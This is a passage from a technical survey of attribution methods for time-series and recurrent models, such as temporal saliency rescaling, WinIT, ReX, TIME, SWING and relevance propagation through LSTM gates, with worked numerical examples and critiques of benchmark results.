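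They may well do so. In the simple recurrent network from the first section, $h_t = \sigma(W^{in} x_t + W^{rec} h_{t-1} + b)$, the gradients for step $t$ are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = (W^{in})^{\top} \delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the prediction to the sums inside the brackets at that step. The matrix $W^{in}$ is the same at every step. With one hidden unit, the gradient of variable $d$ at step $t$ is simply $w_d\,\delta_t$. Suppose that variable A carries the signal at step 1 and variable B at step 2. The unit needs a weight for each, so the map also marks B at step 1 and A at step 2. Those marks are correct, because a change in either cell would change the output. A network with more hidden units can separate the four cells, but training doesn't force it to. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, and shared weights are probably only part of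 it.

They also trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the same windows, treating each 50 × 50 grid as a picture, and the saliency maps picked out the informative cells fairly accurately. This result seems to favour flat inputs, but they had changed the model and kept the explanation methods the same. An image network slides a small filter along both axes, so its first layer combines each cell only with its neighbours in the grid, whereas the first layer of the temporal convolutional network (TCN) in the comparison combines all the variables of a step. A bank that runs a GRU can't get a sharper map for the GRU this way. It would have to train an image network, and the map would explain that network instead.

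The image network also benefited from the informative cells in the box datasets being next to one another, whereas the order of the variables in a hospital table is usually arbitrary. Ismail and colleagues warn against reading the result as advice to treat time series as images, because doing so makes the input larger and often makes the predictions worse.

The TCN too produced clear maps when it was given a handwritten digit as a single variable over 784 steps. The maps were harder to read with two variables over 392 steps or 28 variables over 28 steps, which suggests that the problem arises when several variables share a time step.

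### Rescaling a saliency map

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores the steps before it scores the variables within them. It works on top of any saliency method $R$:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each step $t$, set all the variables at that step to zero and compute the map again. Add up the absolute changes over all cells to get the step's score, $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.
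3. For each step whose score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, set one variable to zero at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives the variable's score, $\Delta_{t,d}^{\text{variable}}$. Steps below the threshold get zero.
4. Multiply the two scores.

The gains with a TCN were moderate. AUPR combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUPR, fixed box | AUPR, moving box |
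|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

TSR needs about $T + T(1-\alpha)D$ maps, where $\alpha$ is the share of steps it skips. For a 50 × 50 window, this is 2,550 maps if it skips no steps and 300 if it skips 90% of them. TSR didn't improve SmoothGrad, possibly because of the noise SmoothGrad adds.

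The paper's text and pseudocode differ on step 3. In the text, the algorithm masks a variable at one time step, but the pseudocode sets $\overline{X}_{i,:} = 0$, which masks the variable's whole history. Masking the whole history gives a variable the same score at every step, so the final map is one number per step multiplied by one number per variable, and it can't show that variable A mattered at step 1 and variable B at step 2. The two box datasets in the table would not reveal this weakness, because every variable in a box is informative at every step in the box. The paper also lists a variant that deliberately masks whole histories and needs only $T + D = 100$ maps, so it is worth checking which version a TSR implementation uses.

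TSR with plain gradients also fails on linear models. In the running example $h_t = a \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t$, the gradient of each cell is fixed at $a^{T-t}$, so masking a reading never changes the map and every score is zero. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, but their scores no longer add up to the prediction after rescaling.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, simplified the method by measuring changes in the model's output instead of changes in a saliency map. Their version masks each step and then each cell, and multiplies the two changes:

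$$\phi_{t,d} = \bigl|F(X) - F(X \text{ without step } t)\bigr| \times \bigl|F(X) - F(X \text{ without cell } (t,d))\bigr|.$$

The algorithm also normalises the step scores. It makes $T + TD$ model calls for $T$ time steps and $D$ variables, or 576 for a forecaster that reads five variables over 96 hourly steps. On the forecasting model iTransformer, WinTSR took an average of 6.3 minutes, compared with 1,002 for TSR.

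Islam and Fox compared eleven methods on electricity, traffic and hospital data with five models, including one built on a language model. They masked the top-ranked 5% to 15% of cells and, in a separate test, everything except those cells. WinTSR came first on all three datasets, with average ranks of 1.4, 1.4 and 2.4. Plain feature ablation, which ignores time, came second on all three, with average ranks of 2.6, 2.8 and 3.6. It did better than TSR, Dynamask and WinIT, which were designed for time series. The test may favour ablation because both work by masking cells, but the result is much better for flat explanations than the 2020 benchmark was.

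Multiplying by the step's score can also give a score of zero to cells that matter. In the shock example from the previous section, the heart rate at step 2 contributes +0.3 and the blood pressure −0.3. Ablation gives each a score of 0.3. The two contributions cancel when the whole step is masked, so WinTSR gives both cells zero before normalisation.

*DynSurvX* (2026), a method for models that predict survival from patients' records, assigns credit in the opposite order. It first computes a Shapley value for each variable's whole history, then Shapley values for time intervals within that history. Each variable has its own intervals, so the explanation can show that one variable mattered early and another late.

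### Why a score for each cell leaves out order

Suppose two fraud models read the same two events, a login followed by a change of settings. Model P raises an alarm whenever both events are present. Model Q raises one only if the login comes first.

| Sequence | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| login, settings change | 1 | 1 |
| login, nothing | 0 | 0 |
| nothing, settings change | 0 | 0 |
| nothing, nothing | 0 | 0 |
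| settings change, login | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows are the four coalitions of a Shapley calculation. The two models give the same outputs for all of them, so each event gets ½ under either model. Interaction scores use the same four outputs, so they can't distinguish the models either. The models differ only in the last row, which the calculation never evaluates because it replaces events without moving the others. To test whether order matters, the analyst has to change the order of the events.

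Additive models are an exception, because a flat explanation that lists their weights captures every effect of order. If the last two readings in the running example are 1 and 3 and $a = 0.5$, they contribute 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5 to the output. In the opposite order they would contribute 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. The reader needs the weights as well as the attributions, because each attribution combines a position's weight with the value at that position.

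### Rules about position and distance

*ReX* (Liu and Zhang, AAAI 2025) gives an example from an LSTM that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The LSTM classifies "He never fails in any exam" as positive and a sentence about a student who "never attends any lecture, so he fails" as negative. Anchors, a method that looks for a simple rule sufficient for the prediction, returns the same rule for both sentences, that "never" and "fails" are present, even though one rule can't be sufficient for two opposite predictions.

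ReX adds statements about order to the vocabulary of the explanation. A position predicate is true of a sequence $z$ if it contains a value like the original $x_k$ at a position that meets some condition:

$$p_{k,d,\text{op}}(z) = 1 \iff \text{some } z_i \approx x_k \text{ and } i \;\text{op}\; d.$$

Here op is one of $=, <, >, \le, \ge$. A distance predicate does the same for a pair of values:

$$p_{k,l,d,\text{op}}(z) = 1 \iff \text{some } z_i \approx x_k,\; z_j \approx x_l \text{ and } j - i \;\text{op}\; d.$$

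With these predicates, the rule for the positive sentence is that "fails" comes exactly one place after "never", and the rule for the negative sentence is that "fails" comes at least two places after "never".

The explanation method also needs examples in which the order differs. ReX takes the altered sequences that Anchors or KernelSHAP already produces, deletes some of their elements and swaps two others. The rest of the method stays the same. Deleting elements requires a model that accepts sequences of different lengths, as recurrent models and transformers usually do.

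Liu and Zhang tested ReX with KernelSHAP and with LIME, an older method that also fits a simple linear model to a model's outputs on altered inputs. They measured fidelity as the share of altered inputs for which the fitted linear model predicted the right class. Every row of the table except the last is for sentence classification.

| Model explained | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP with ReX | LIME | LIME with ReX |
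|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| BERT | 58.0% | 83.8% | 55.8% | 68.2% |
| T5 | 66.2% | 73.6% | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-2 | 56.1% | 69.3% | 51.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 | 51.1% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 62.7% |
| Recurrent anomaly detector | 62.9% | 77.4% | 62.3% | 80.1% |

The improvement is consistent, but its size depends on which altered inputs the test uses. If they include deletions, plain KernelSHAP is at a disadvantage. Each of its predicates is true only if a given position, such as the fifth, still holds its original word. One early deletion shifts every later word and makes almost all the later predicates false. The gain would then come partly from testing KernelSHAP on changes it was never meant to describe.

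In a user study, Liu and Zhang showed 19 computer science students five sentences with the LSTM's classifications and the rules from Anchors, with and without ReX. The students then predicted how the LSTM would classify new sentences. Without ReX, they answered 44% of the time, and 48% of those answers were right. With ReX, they answered 69% of the time, and 87% of those answers were right.

The evidence for numerical time series is thin. ReX was tested on an anomaly detector for electrocardiograms, using only the nine anomalous recordings in the test set. In one recording, Anchors explained an alarm at reading 428 by the eight readings from 412 to 419. With ReX, the explanation was that readings 413 and 425 kept their values and had at least three readings between them. This is shorter and includes a delay, but a cardiologist would still have to work out what it means. ReX raised the share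 of altered recordings to which the Anchors rules applied from 4.6% to 8.7%, while the rules' precision fell slightly, from 90.4% to 89.1%. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that realistic alterations are hard to define for data such as stock prices.

ReX also gives up some of the simplicity of Shapley values. "One place after" and "at least one place after" can't be switched on and off independently, as players can, so the coefficients are better read as a description of the fitted linear model. There can also be many coefficients. For the anomaly detector, Liu and Zhang considered only the 20 steps before each alarm, but those already allow thousands of distance predicates. Computation time rose from 0.13 to 3.97 seconds for KernelSHAP on the LSTM and from 267 to 291 seconds on the anomaly detector.

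### Shuffling values within a window

A more direct way to test for order is to keep all of a variable's values and shuffle them in time. Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, built a method called TIME around this idea. It describes how a model behaves over a whole test set, so it doesn't explain single predictions. For hospital records, it treats each variable as follows:

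1. Exchange the variable's whole history between patients at random and measure how much the model's average error rises. If the rise is not significant, stop.
2. Find the stretch of time that matters. Exchange only the beginning of the history, and use a binary search to find the longest beginning that raises the error by no more than a small share of the total. Do the same from the end. The steps in between are the important window.
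3. Shuffle each patient's own values within that window. If the error rises significantly, the model depends on their order.

The significance test repeats each operation many times. If $m$ of $R$ random rearrangements leave the error no higher than the original, the p-value is $(m+1)/(R+1)$. With 50 rearrangements, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. TIME also corrects for the number of tests, because with dozens of variables some would look significant by chance.

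The shuffle must be restricted to the important window. If a model uses only the last ten hours, shuffling the whole history moves older values into those hours and raises the error, even if the model just averages the ten values and ignores their order.

A positive result from shuffling doesn't show that the model has learned a pattern such as a rise followed by a fall. In the running example, shuffling changes the output because recent readings have larger weights. Shuffling can also turn a smooth heart rate into a jagged one that no patient would have, and the model's error may rise for that reason alone. An analyst can check for simple recency by fitting one fixed weight per step to the model's outputs. If these weights reproduce the outputs well, they are enough to describe the order effect.

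On 100 artificial datasets of ten variables and 20 steps, TIME found 93% of the relevant variables, and 4% of the variables it reported were irrelevant. The next-best method, which exchanged single cells between samples, found 84%, and 16% of the variables it reported were irrelevant. TIME used 4.9 windows on average, close to the correct five, compared with 9.3 for the single-cell method. However, the data suited TIME because each relevant variable had exactly one important window, an assumption built into the method. TIME detected order within windows less reliably than it detected the windows themselves.

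Sood and Craven then applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 inputs over 48 hours. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. TIME found 31 important inputs. Most of their windows covered the later hours, and order mattered for some of them. To check the selection, Sood and Craven removed everything else and retrained the model:

| Inputs kept | AUROC | Separate windows |
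|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | – |
| Chosen by TIME | 0.835 | 31 |
| Chosen by exchanging single cells | 0.837 | 225 |
| Chosen at random | 0.801 | 31 |

The flat method chose inputs as well as TIME did. TIME's advantage here is that a doctor has 31 windows to read instead of 225, and some are marked to show that the order matters.

### Effects that arrive late

A reading can also affect a prediction several steps later. FIT misses such effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduced WinIT to include them.

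Removing a single reading often achieves little, because later readings of the same variable contain much of the same information. WinIT therefore removes a whole stretch. Let $i_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when the analyst removes a variable from step $a$ through step $b$. The importance of the reading at step $a$ for that prediction is

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b \quad (a < b), \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b.$$

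$I(a,b)$ is the additional change in the prediction at step $b$ from removing the reading at $a$ when all the later ones are already gone. As in FIT, a trained generator fills in the removed readings, here from the history before $a$. To get one score for each cell, WinIT averages $I(a,b)$ over the prediction at step $a$ and the following $N-1$ predictions.

In the two-step series from the section on replacement values, $X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$, the model is $f = x_2$ and both readings are 1. If the generator is perfect, removing both readings lowers the expected output from 1 to 0, so $i_1^2 = 1$. Removing only the second lowers it to 0.8, so $i_2^2 = 0.2$. The first reading gets the difference, 0.8, and the second gets 0.2, so WinIT credits mediated influence. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 preprint, in which WinIT scored zero on all three test models. The preprint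 may have adapted the method in a way that removed the effect.

When the scores for one prediction are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the change from removing the whole stretch. But $i_a^b$ measures only the size of a change, not its direction. If a model adds two independent readings of 1 and −1, and the replacement values are 0, removing the second changes the output by 1 and removing both changes it by 0, so the first reading gets a score of −1. Such negative scores can cancel positive ones when scores are averaged over predictions. The generator also ignores the current values of the other variables, so a generated heart rate may not fit the real blood pressure.

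Leung and colleagues tested the method on three artificial series in which a spike in one series switches the correct label from 0 to 1. The label switches immediately in one version and two steps later in the other. The table gives each method's AUPRC for finding the decisive spike.

| Method | Immediate switch | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network | 0.887 | 0.883 |
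| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 |

The delay made almost no difference to DeepLIFT or Dynamask, and integrated gradients did slightly better with it. These methods can attribute a prediction to any earlier cell, whereas the two methods that collapsed compare predictions at the time step of the reading. A flat explanation of the whole window can therefore handle a delay without special design.

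WinIT needs a window long enough to cover the delay. Its performance on the delayed spikes rose until $N = 3$, which covers the current step and the two steps of delay, and then stayed level. On hospital data from MIMIC-III, masking the 50 readings that WinIT ranked highest for each patient reduced the model's AUROC by 0.099, compared with 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.020 for integrated gradients. WinIT stayed ahead of the other methods when the readings were masked in different ways, but the order of the others changed.

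Averaging $I(a,b)$ into a single score for each reading also removes the length of the delay. To see how long a drop in blood pressure keeps affecting the risk estimate, an analyst can plot $I(a,b)$ against $b - a$ before averaging.

When a model forecasts many steps ahead, tomorrow's forecast may depend on different past readings than next week's. *NVExplain* (2026) produces a table of scores with one row for each past delay and one column for each future step. The scores are based on how much the model's internal state changes as the window moves forward, but a large change in the state need not affect the forecast. The method also spreads the scores for later forecasts over a longer history by design, so this pattern in the table is not evidence that the model itself uses a longer history for later forecasts. Running a flat method once for each forecast step, as described earlier, avoids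 this.

### Explaining a change in the prediction

Someone who watches a risk score over time often wants to know why it has just changed. A sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% an hour ago and bad news if it was 10%. An explanation of the current score alone gives the same answer in both cases. *Delta-XAI*, by Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), handles this by explaining the difference between two predictions as if it were the output of a single model:

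$$g(X) = F(\text{window ending at } T_2) - F(\text{window ending at } T_1).$$

The input of $g$ covers the time span of both windows, and any of the earlier methods can explain $g$. *DeltaSHAP*, a related method for patient monitoring, computes signed Shapley values for the change between consecutive predictions.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't need this construction. Because both are linear, the analyst can explain each prediction separately and subtract one explanation from the other to explain the change, provided that the replacement values stay fixed. Kim and colleagues prove that the change then splits into the contribution of new readings, the changed contribution of readings in both windows, and the lost contribution of readings that have dropped out.

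In the running example, the window has four steps and $a = 0.5$, so the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The readings are 8, 0, 0, 4 and 1, preceded by a 0. When the fifth reading, 1, arrives, the score falls from 5 to 3.

| Reading | Value | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change | SWING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | dropped out | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
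| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | not yet there | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

Compared with a replacement value of zero, the new reading raised the score by 1, but the score fell overall because reading 4 lost half its weight and reading 1 left the window. A nurse who looked only at the newest reading would miss both causes.

Subtraction can go wrong when the attributions come from sampling, because the errors of two separate KernelSHAP runs add up while the change may be small. It is safer to use the same coalitions and background windows for both predictions, or to run KernelSHAP on $g$. Subtraction also fails for methods that aren't linear. Kim and colleagues found that it gave misleading results for Dynamask.

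The last column of the table comes from SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), which Kim and colleagues developed to avoid unrealistic inputs. SWING starts from the window one step before each of the two predictions and moves through the real windows in between, instead of following a straight line from an all-zero window. It averages the results from both starting points, and the attributions still add up to the change in the prediction.

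SWING compares each reading with whatever held the same place in an earlier window, which changes what its scores mean. In the example, the new reading of 1 gets −1, partly because it took the place of a 4. Reading 3, which is zero, also gets −1, because two steps earlier its place in the window held the 8. For a linear model like this one, the simple subtraction is easier to understand. The argument for SWING applies to nonlinear networks that behave erratically on unrealistic windows. Kim and colleagues report that it outperformed 14 adapted methods across several datasets and models, and that ordinary integrated gradients often outperformed newer methods designed for time series.

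A later test did not confirm SWING's advantage. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) used SWING, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients to explain changes in an anomaly score for simulated data-centre temperatures. For each of 50 changes, they zeroed up to eight of each method's top-ranked cells and measured how much the change in the score shrank. The average reduction was 0.026 for KernelSHAP, 0.024 for integrated gradients with a zero baseline and −0.015 for SWING, so masking SWING's top cells made the change larger on average. KernelSHAP did best even though it used only 100 samples for 168 cells, too few to determine all their values.

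The example in the table suggests a reason. Setting reading 4 to zero removes the whole fall in the score, yet SWING assigns that reading no importance. Setting reading 5 to zero makes the fall larger, from 2 to 3. So a test that masks with zeros favours methods that compare readings with zero. Kim and colleagues instead masked each reading with the previous value, which is closer to the comparison SWING makes. Each test may have favoured the methods that shared its replacement rule. The later test also covered only one trained model and one simulated stream.

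Rajkumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how often to compute a new explanation. Their controller computes one when the score departs from its recent average by more than usual, when the inputs shift abruptly, or when the last explanation is more than 60 steps old. In a timing test, this reduced the average time per reading from 63 to 10 milliseconds. With a reading every ten seconds, the saving hardly matters for one stream, but in a data centre it would let one graphics processor cover about 1,000 streams instead of 160.

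The controller computed a new explanation during 12 of the 13 faults in the simulated test data. On real data from three servers, it did so during every fault, compared with 83% of faults when the same number of explanations were computed at regular intervals. On another public dataset, the figures were 75% and 53%. Between updates, the operator sees a faded copy of the last explanation, labeled with its age. That copy explains an earlier change in the score and can be wrong for the current one.

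## Tracing a prediction back through the recurrent computation

An analyst who can see a model's weights and hidden states can trace a prediction back from the output to $h_T$, then to $h_{T-1}$, and so on to the inputs. In the simplest recurrent model, this gives the same numbers as a flat explanation. The results differ once the model has gates, because a gate multiplies two quantities and the analyst needs a rule for dividing the credit between them.

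### The running example, with and without a gate

The running example, $h_t = a \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t$, unrolls into a sum in which step $t$ contributes $a^{T-t} x_t$. With $a = 0.5$ and the readings 8, 0, 0 and 4 from the previous section, the last reading contributes 4 to the output of 5. The first contributes 1, because each of the three later hidden states halves it, from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1. In a window of ten steps, the first reading is multiplied by $a$ nine times, which leaves 0.2% of its value at $a = 0.5$ and 39% at $a = 0.9$.

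Flat Shapley values with zero as the replacement value exactly equal the traced values, because each cell adds a fixed amount regardless of which other cells are in the coalition. For this model, tracing adds only the path that each reading took.

Now suppose the model has a second variable, a reset signal $r_t$ that can erase the past:

$$h_t = (1 - r_t)\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The factor $1 - r_t$ is a gate. If the readings are 4 and 1, with a reset at the second step, the state is 4 after the first step and $0 \times 4 + 1 = 1$ after the second. A model without a gate, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t - 2r_t$, produces the same two states, since its second state is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 - 2 = 1$.

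| | First reading | Second reading | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley values, either model | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Tracing, model without a gate | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Tracing, gated model with the gate held at its real value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The flat explanation is identical for both models, although the first reading still contributes to the output of only one. If a nurse later corrects the first reading to 8, the output of the model without a gate rises from 1 to 3, while the gated model's output stays at 1.

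Tracing has a limitation too, because it assigns the reset an attribution of zero even though the output would have been 5 without it. An analyst can partly correct for this by listing the gate values next to the attributions, which shows that the gate was closed at step 2.

### The gradient through time

A small change in $x_t$ changes $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to the output. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

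$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Only the product in brackets has more factors for earlier steps. In the running example every factor is $a$, so the product is $a^{T-t}$. In a simple recurrent network with one hidden unit, each factor is the recurrent weight times the slope of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, its slope never exceeds ¼, so a recurrent weight of 2 gives factors of at most 0.5.

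Products of many such factors approach zero. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which makes recurrent networks hard to train on long sequences. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) argues that vanishing gradients also make saliency maps fade towards the start of the window, even in LSTMs.

An LSTM keeps a memory vector $c_t$ with the update

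$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the new content, the input gate $i_t$ scales how much of it enters, the forget gate $f_t$ scales how much of the old memory stays, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An output gate $o_t$ then gives the hidden state $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Along the memory, the product in the gradient is $f_T \cdots f_{t+1}$. Over 99 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the gradient and a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 37%.

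Ismail and colleagues derived a much faster decay because their approximation multiplies each forget gate by $o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t))$. That factor comes from converting the memory into the hidden state, which happens only once along the memory path, at the end of the sequence. Repeating it at every step exaggerates the fading. If the factor were 0.5 throughout, their approximation would leave about $10^{-30}$ of the gradient for a forget gate of 0.99, instead of a third. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) explains more accurately that the first input can count as much as the last when the forget gates are at or near 1, so whether an LSTM's map fades depends on the gates it has learned.

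### Has the model forgotten, or is the map wrong?

A small gradient at an early step can be correct. In the running example with $a = 0.5$, replacing a first reading of 8 by zero changes the output ten steps into the window by only 0.016. The model retains almost nothing of that reading by then, so the map should be blank at the start.

Near-zero attribution at the early steps can also hide the most important reading. For example, the unit $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$ works like a switch. A first reading of 1 sends the state to 0.995, and it stays there as long as the later readings are zero. If the first reading is also zero, the state stays at zero. The first reading thus accounts for the entire output, yet after ten steps the gradient with respect to it is about $10^{-15}$, because tanh is almost flat near 1. An analyst can check whether the early readings affect the output by replacing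 them and running the model again. It is best to replace a whole stretch at once, as WinIT does.

Ismail and colleagues produced both cases in one experiment. Each input was a window of noise with 100 steps and 100 variables, and a box of cells inside it carried the signal, as in their later benchmark. The table shows the overlap between the saliency map and the input values.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
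|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Last 30 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the signal came first, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so a map should not be expected to mark the early steps. When the signal was in the middle, the LSTM classified nearly every window correctly and must have used it, but the example map for that case marks only the last few steps, which contain noise.

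The overlap score is weaker evidence than the example map. Its formula penalizes every map for the noise cells, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. A map with the right pattern but very small values would also score near zero.

Input-cell attention, their remedy, changes the network. At every step, an attention mechanism looks at all the inputs so far, computes weights that add up to 1, and passes weighted averages of the inputs to the LSTM in place of the current input alone:

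$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\bigr), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t.$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ is one set of weights. Early inputs have a short path to the output through the late steps, so their gradients no longer have to pass through a long product. When the team applied attention only to the last ten steps, the saliency lasted longer but still faded.

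In a test on real data, the networks had to recognise from brain scans which task a person was doing. Each recording ended with a rest period. Over 70% of the cells in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from this period, although networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells ranked highest in the attention network's map lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore using earlier cells that its own gradients did not highlight, so in this case the fading was at least partly an artefact.

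As with the image network in the previous section, the better map explains a newly trained network, not the LSTM a team already runs. The mechanism also compares each step with all earlier ones, so a window of 100 steps needs 5,050 comparisons. Its predictions were not always the most accurate either. When the box moved from window to window, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 100% for an LSTM with ordinary attention over its hidden states.

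### Relevance propagation and the problem of gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of measuring sensitivity. It starts with the output value, called relevance, and passes it back through the network one operation at a time. Each operation passes back as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

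For sums, the rule is to divide relevance in proportion to what each term added. If neuron $s$ adds up the activations $a_j$ with weights $w_{js}$, then neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\epsilon_s + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j's}}\,R_s,$$

where $\epsilon_s$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Applied to the running example, this rule returns the contributions $a^{T-t} x_t$. The constants in a network also receive a share, which goes no further, so the inputs' relevances may add up to slightly less than the output.

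A product of a gate and a signal has no such natural division. Arras and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the ground that a gate controls the flow of information without being information itself. They also give a mathematical reason. The smallest change that brings the product to zero is to set the signal to zero, since a logistic gate never closes completely. If the new content $z_t$ depends only on the current input, step $t$ then receives

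$$R_t \propto (f_T \cdots f_{t+1})\; i_t z_t,$$

which has the same form as $a^{T-t} x_t$, with a product of forget gates in place of the power of $a$.

They tested this rule against alternatives on arithmetic tasks, where the right attributions are known. Each window contained a series of numbers, of which only two, $n_a$ and then $n_b$, mattered. They trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory unit to compute $n_a + n_b$ and another 50 to compute $n_a - n_b$. On addition, the signal-takes-all rule assigned 99.95% of the relevance to the two numbers that mattered. The rule that gives half to the gate assigned them 54%, and the rule that divides relevance in proportion to the values entering the gate and the signal assigned them 18%. Feature ablation and the gradient multiplied by the input also passed the test.

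Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first. Only the signal-takes-all rule and the gradient multiplied by the input passed. Ablation failed, and a likely reason also affects flat Shapley values. Suppose a network treats a lone number as the first one. Its outputs for the four coalitions are then 0, $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_a - n_b$. The Shapley value of the first number is

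$$\tfrac12 n_a + \tfrac12\bigl[(n_a - n_b) - n_b\bigr] = n_a - n_b,$$

and the second number gets zero. Removing the first number changes the role of the second, so methods that remove inputs give a distorted picture of a network that in fact subtracts one number from the other.

The signal-takes-all rule gave worse results when the networks had more memory units, probably because some of them stored the numbers in their gates. On a sentiment task with 1,849 film-review sentences, the rule was about as good as removing one word at a time (ablation) at finding the words that supported a classification, while the other rules for gates were close to random.

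The signal-takes-all rule fails outright when an event acts only through a gate. In a simple game, an agent had to collect a moneybag before coins counted towards its score. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final score from the sequence of moves. The network stored the moneybag event and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The rule gave the moneybag no relevance, although the coins would not have counted without it.

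| Rule | Relevance to the gate | Arithmetic tasks | Moneybag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | none | passes both | missed |
| Equal shares | half | fails both | found |
| Proportional shares | depends on the values | fails both | found |

None of these rules would give the reset any credit in the gated example, because they divide up the value of the product, which is zero when the gate is closed.

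### Contextual decomposition

LRP scores all the inputs in one backward pass. Contextual decomposition, a method by Murdoch and colleagues, instead follows a chosen group of inputs forward. At every step it splits the hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ due to the chosen inputs and a remainder $\gamma_t$, so that $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$. In the running example with readings of 8, 0, 0 and 4, choosing the first reading gives the following split:

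| Step | Reading | $\beta_t$, from the first reading | $\gamma_t$, the remainder | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The final row contains the same contributions as before. The rows above it show how long the reading stayed in the state, which helps answer questions such as how many hours a single high blood-pressure reading keeps affecting a risk score. The chosen group can also be a phrase, an episode or one variable's whole history.

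The split is exact as long as the model only adds and rescales. A gate multiplies two factors, each with a part from the chosen inputs and a part from the remainder, so the product includes cross terms that depend on both. In the gated example, the reset lowers the gate by 1 and the first reading set the state to 4, so the cross term is −4. With the reset as the chosen input, a rule that assigns cross terms to the chosen group gives the reset −4, and a rule that assigns them to the remainder gives it zero. The flat Shapley value of −2 is halfway between. Curved functions such as tanh raise the same difficulty and need their own rule.

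In the tests by Arras and colleagues, contextual decomposition passed the addition test, failed the subtraction test and was among the best methods on sentiment. They had to run it once per time step to get attributions for the whole input. With $T$ runs of $T$ steps each, the computation grows with the square of the window length, so the method is better suited to explaining a few chosen groups of time steps than to attributing every step in the window.

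### State-space models

Selective state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent models with a simpler update than an LSTM:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The update contains no tanh or other curved function of the old state. The matrices $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, which allows the model to keep some inputs and drop others. For one particular window they are just numbers, so the state unrolls into an exact sum:

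$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\bar A_T \cdots \bar A_{t+1}\bigr)\,\bar B_t x_t.$$

This is the general form of $a^{T-t} x_t$. A complete Mamba model stacks many such layers, or blocks, with further gates and normalisation between them, and most of the difficulty in tracing a prediction back comes from this added structure.

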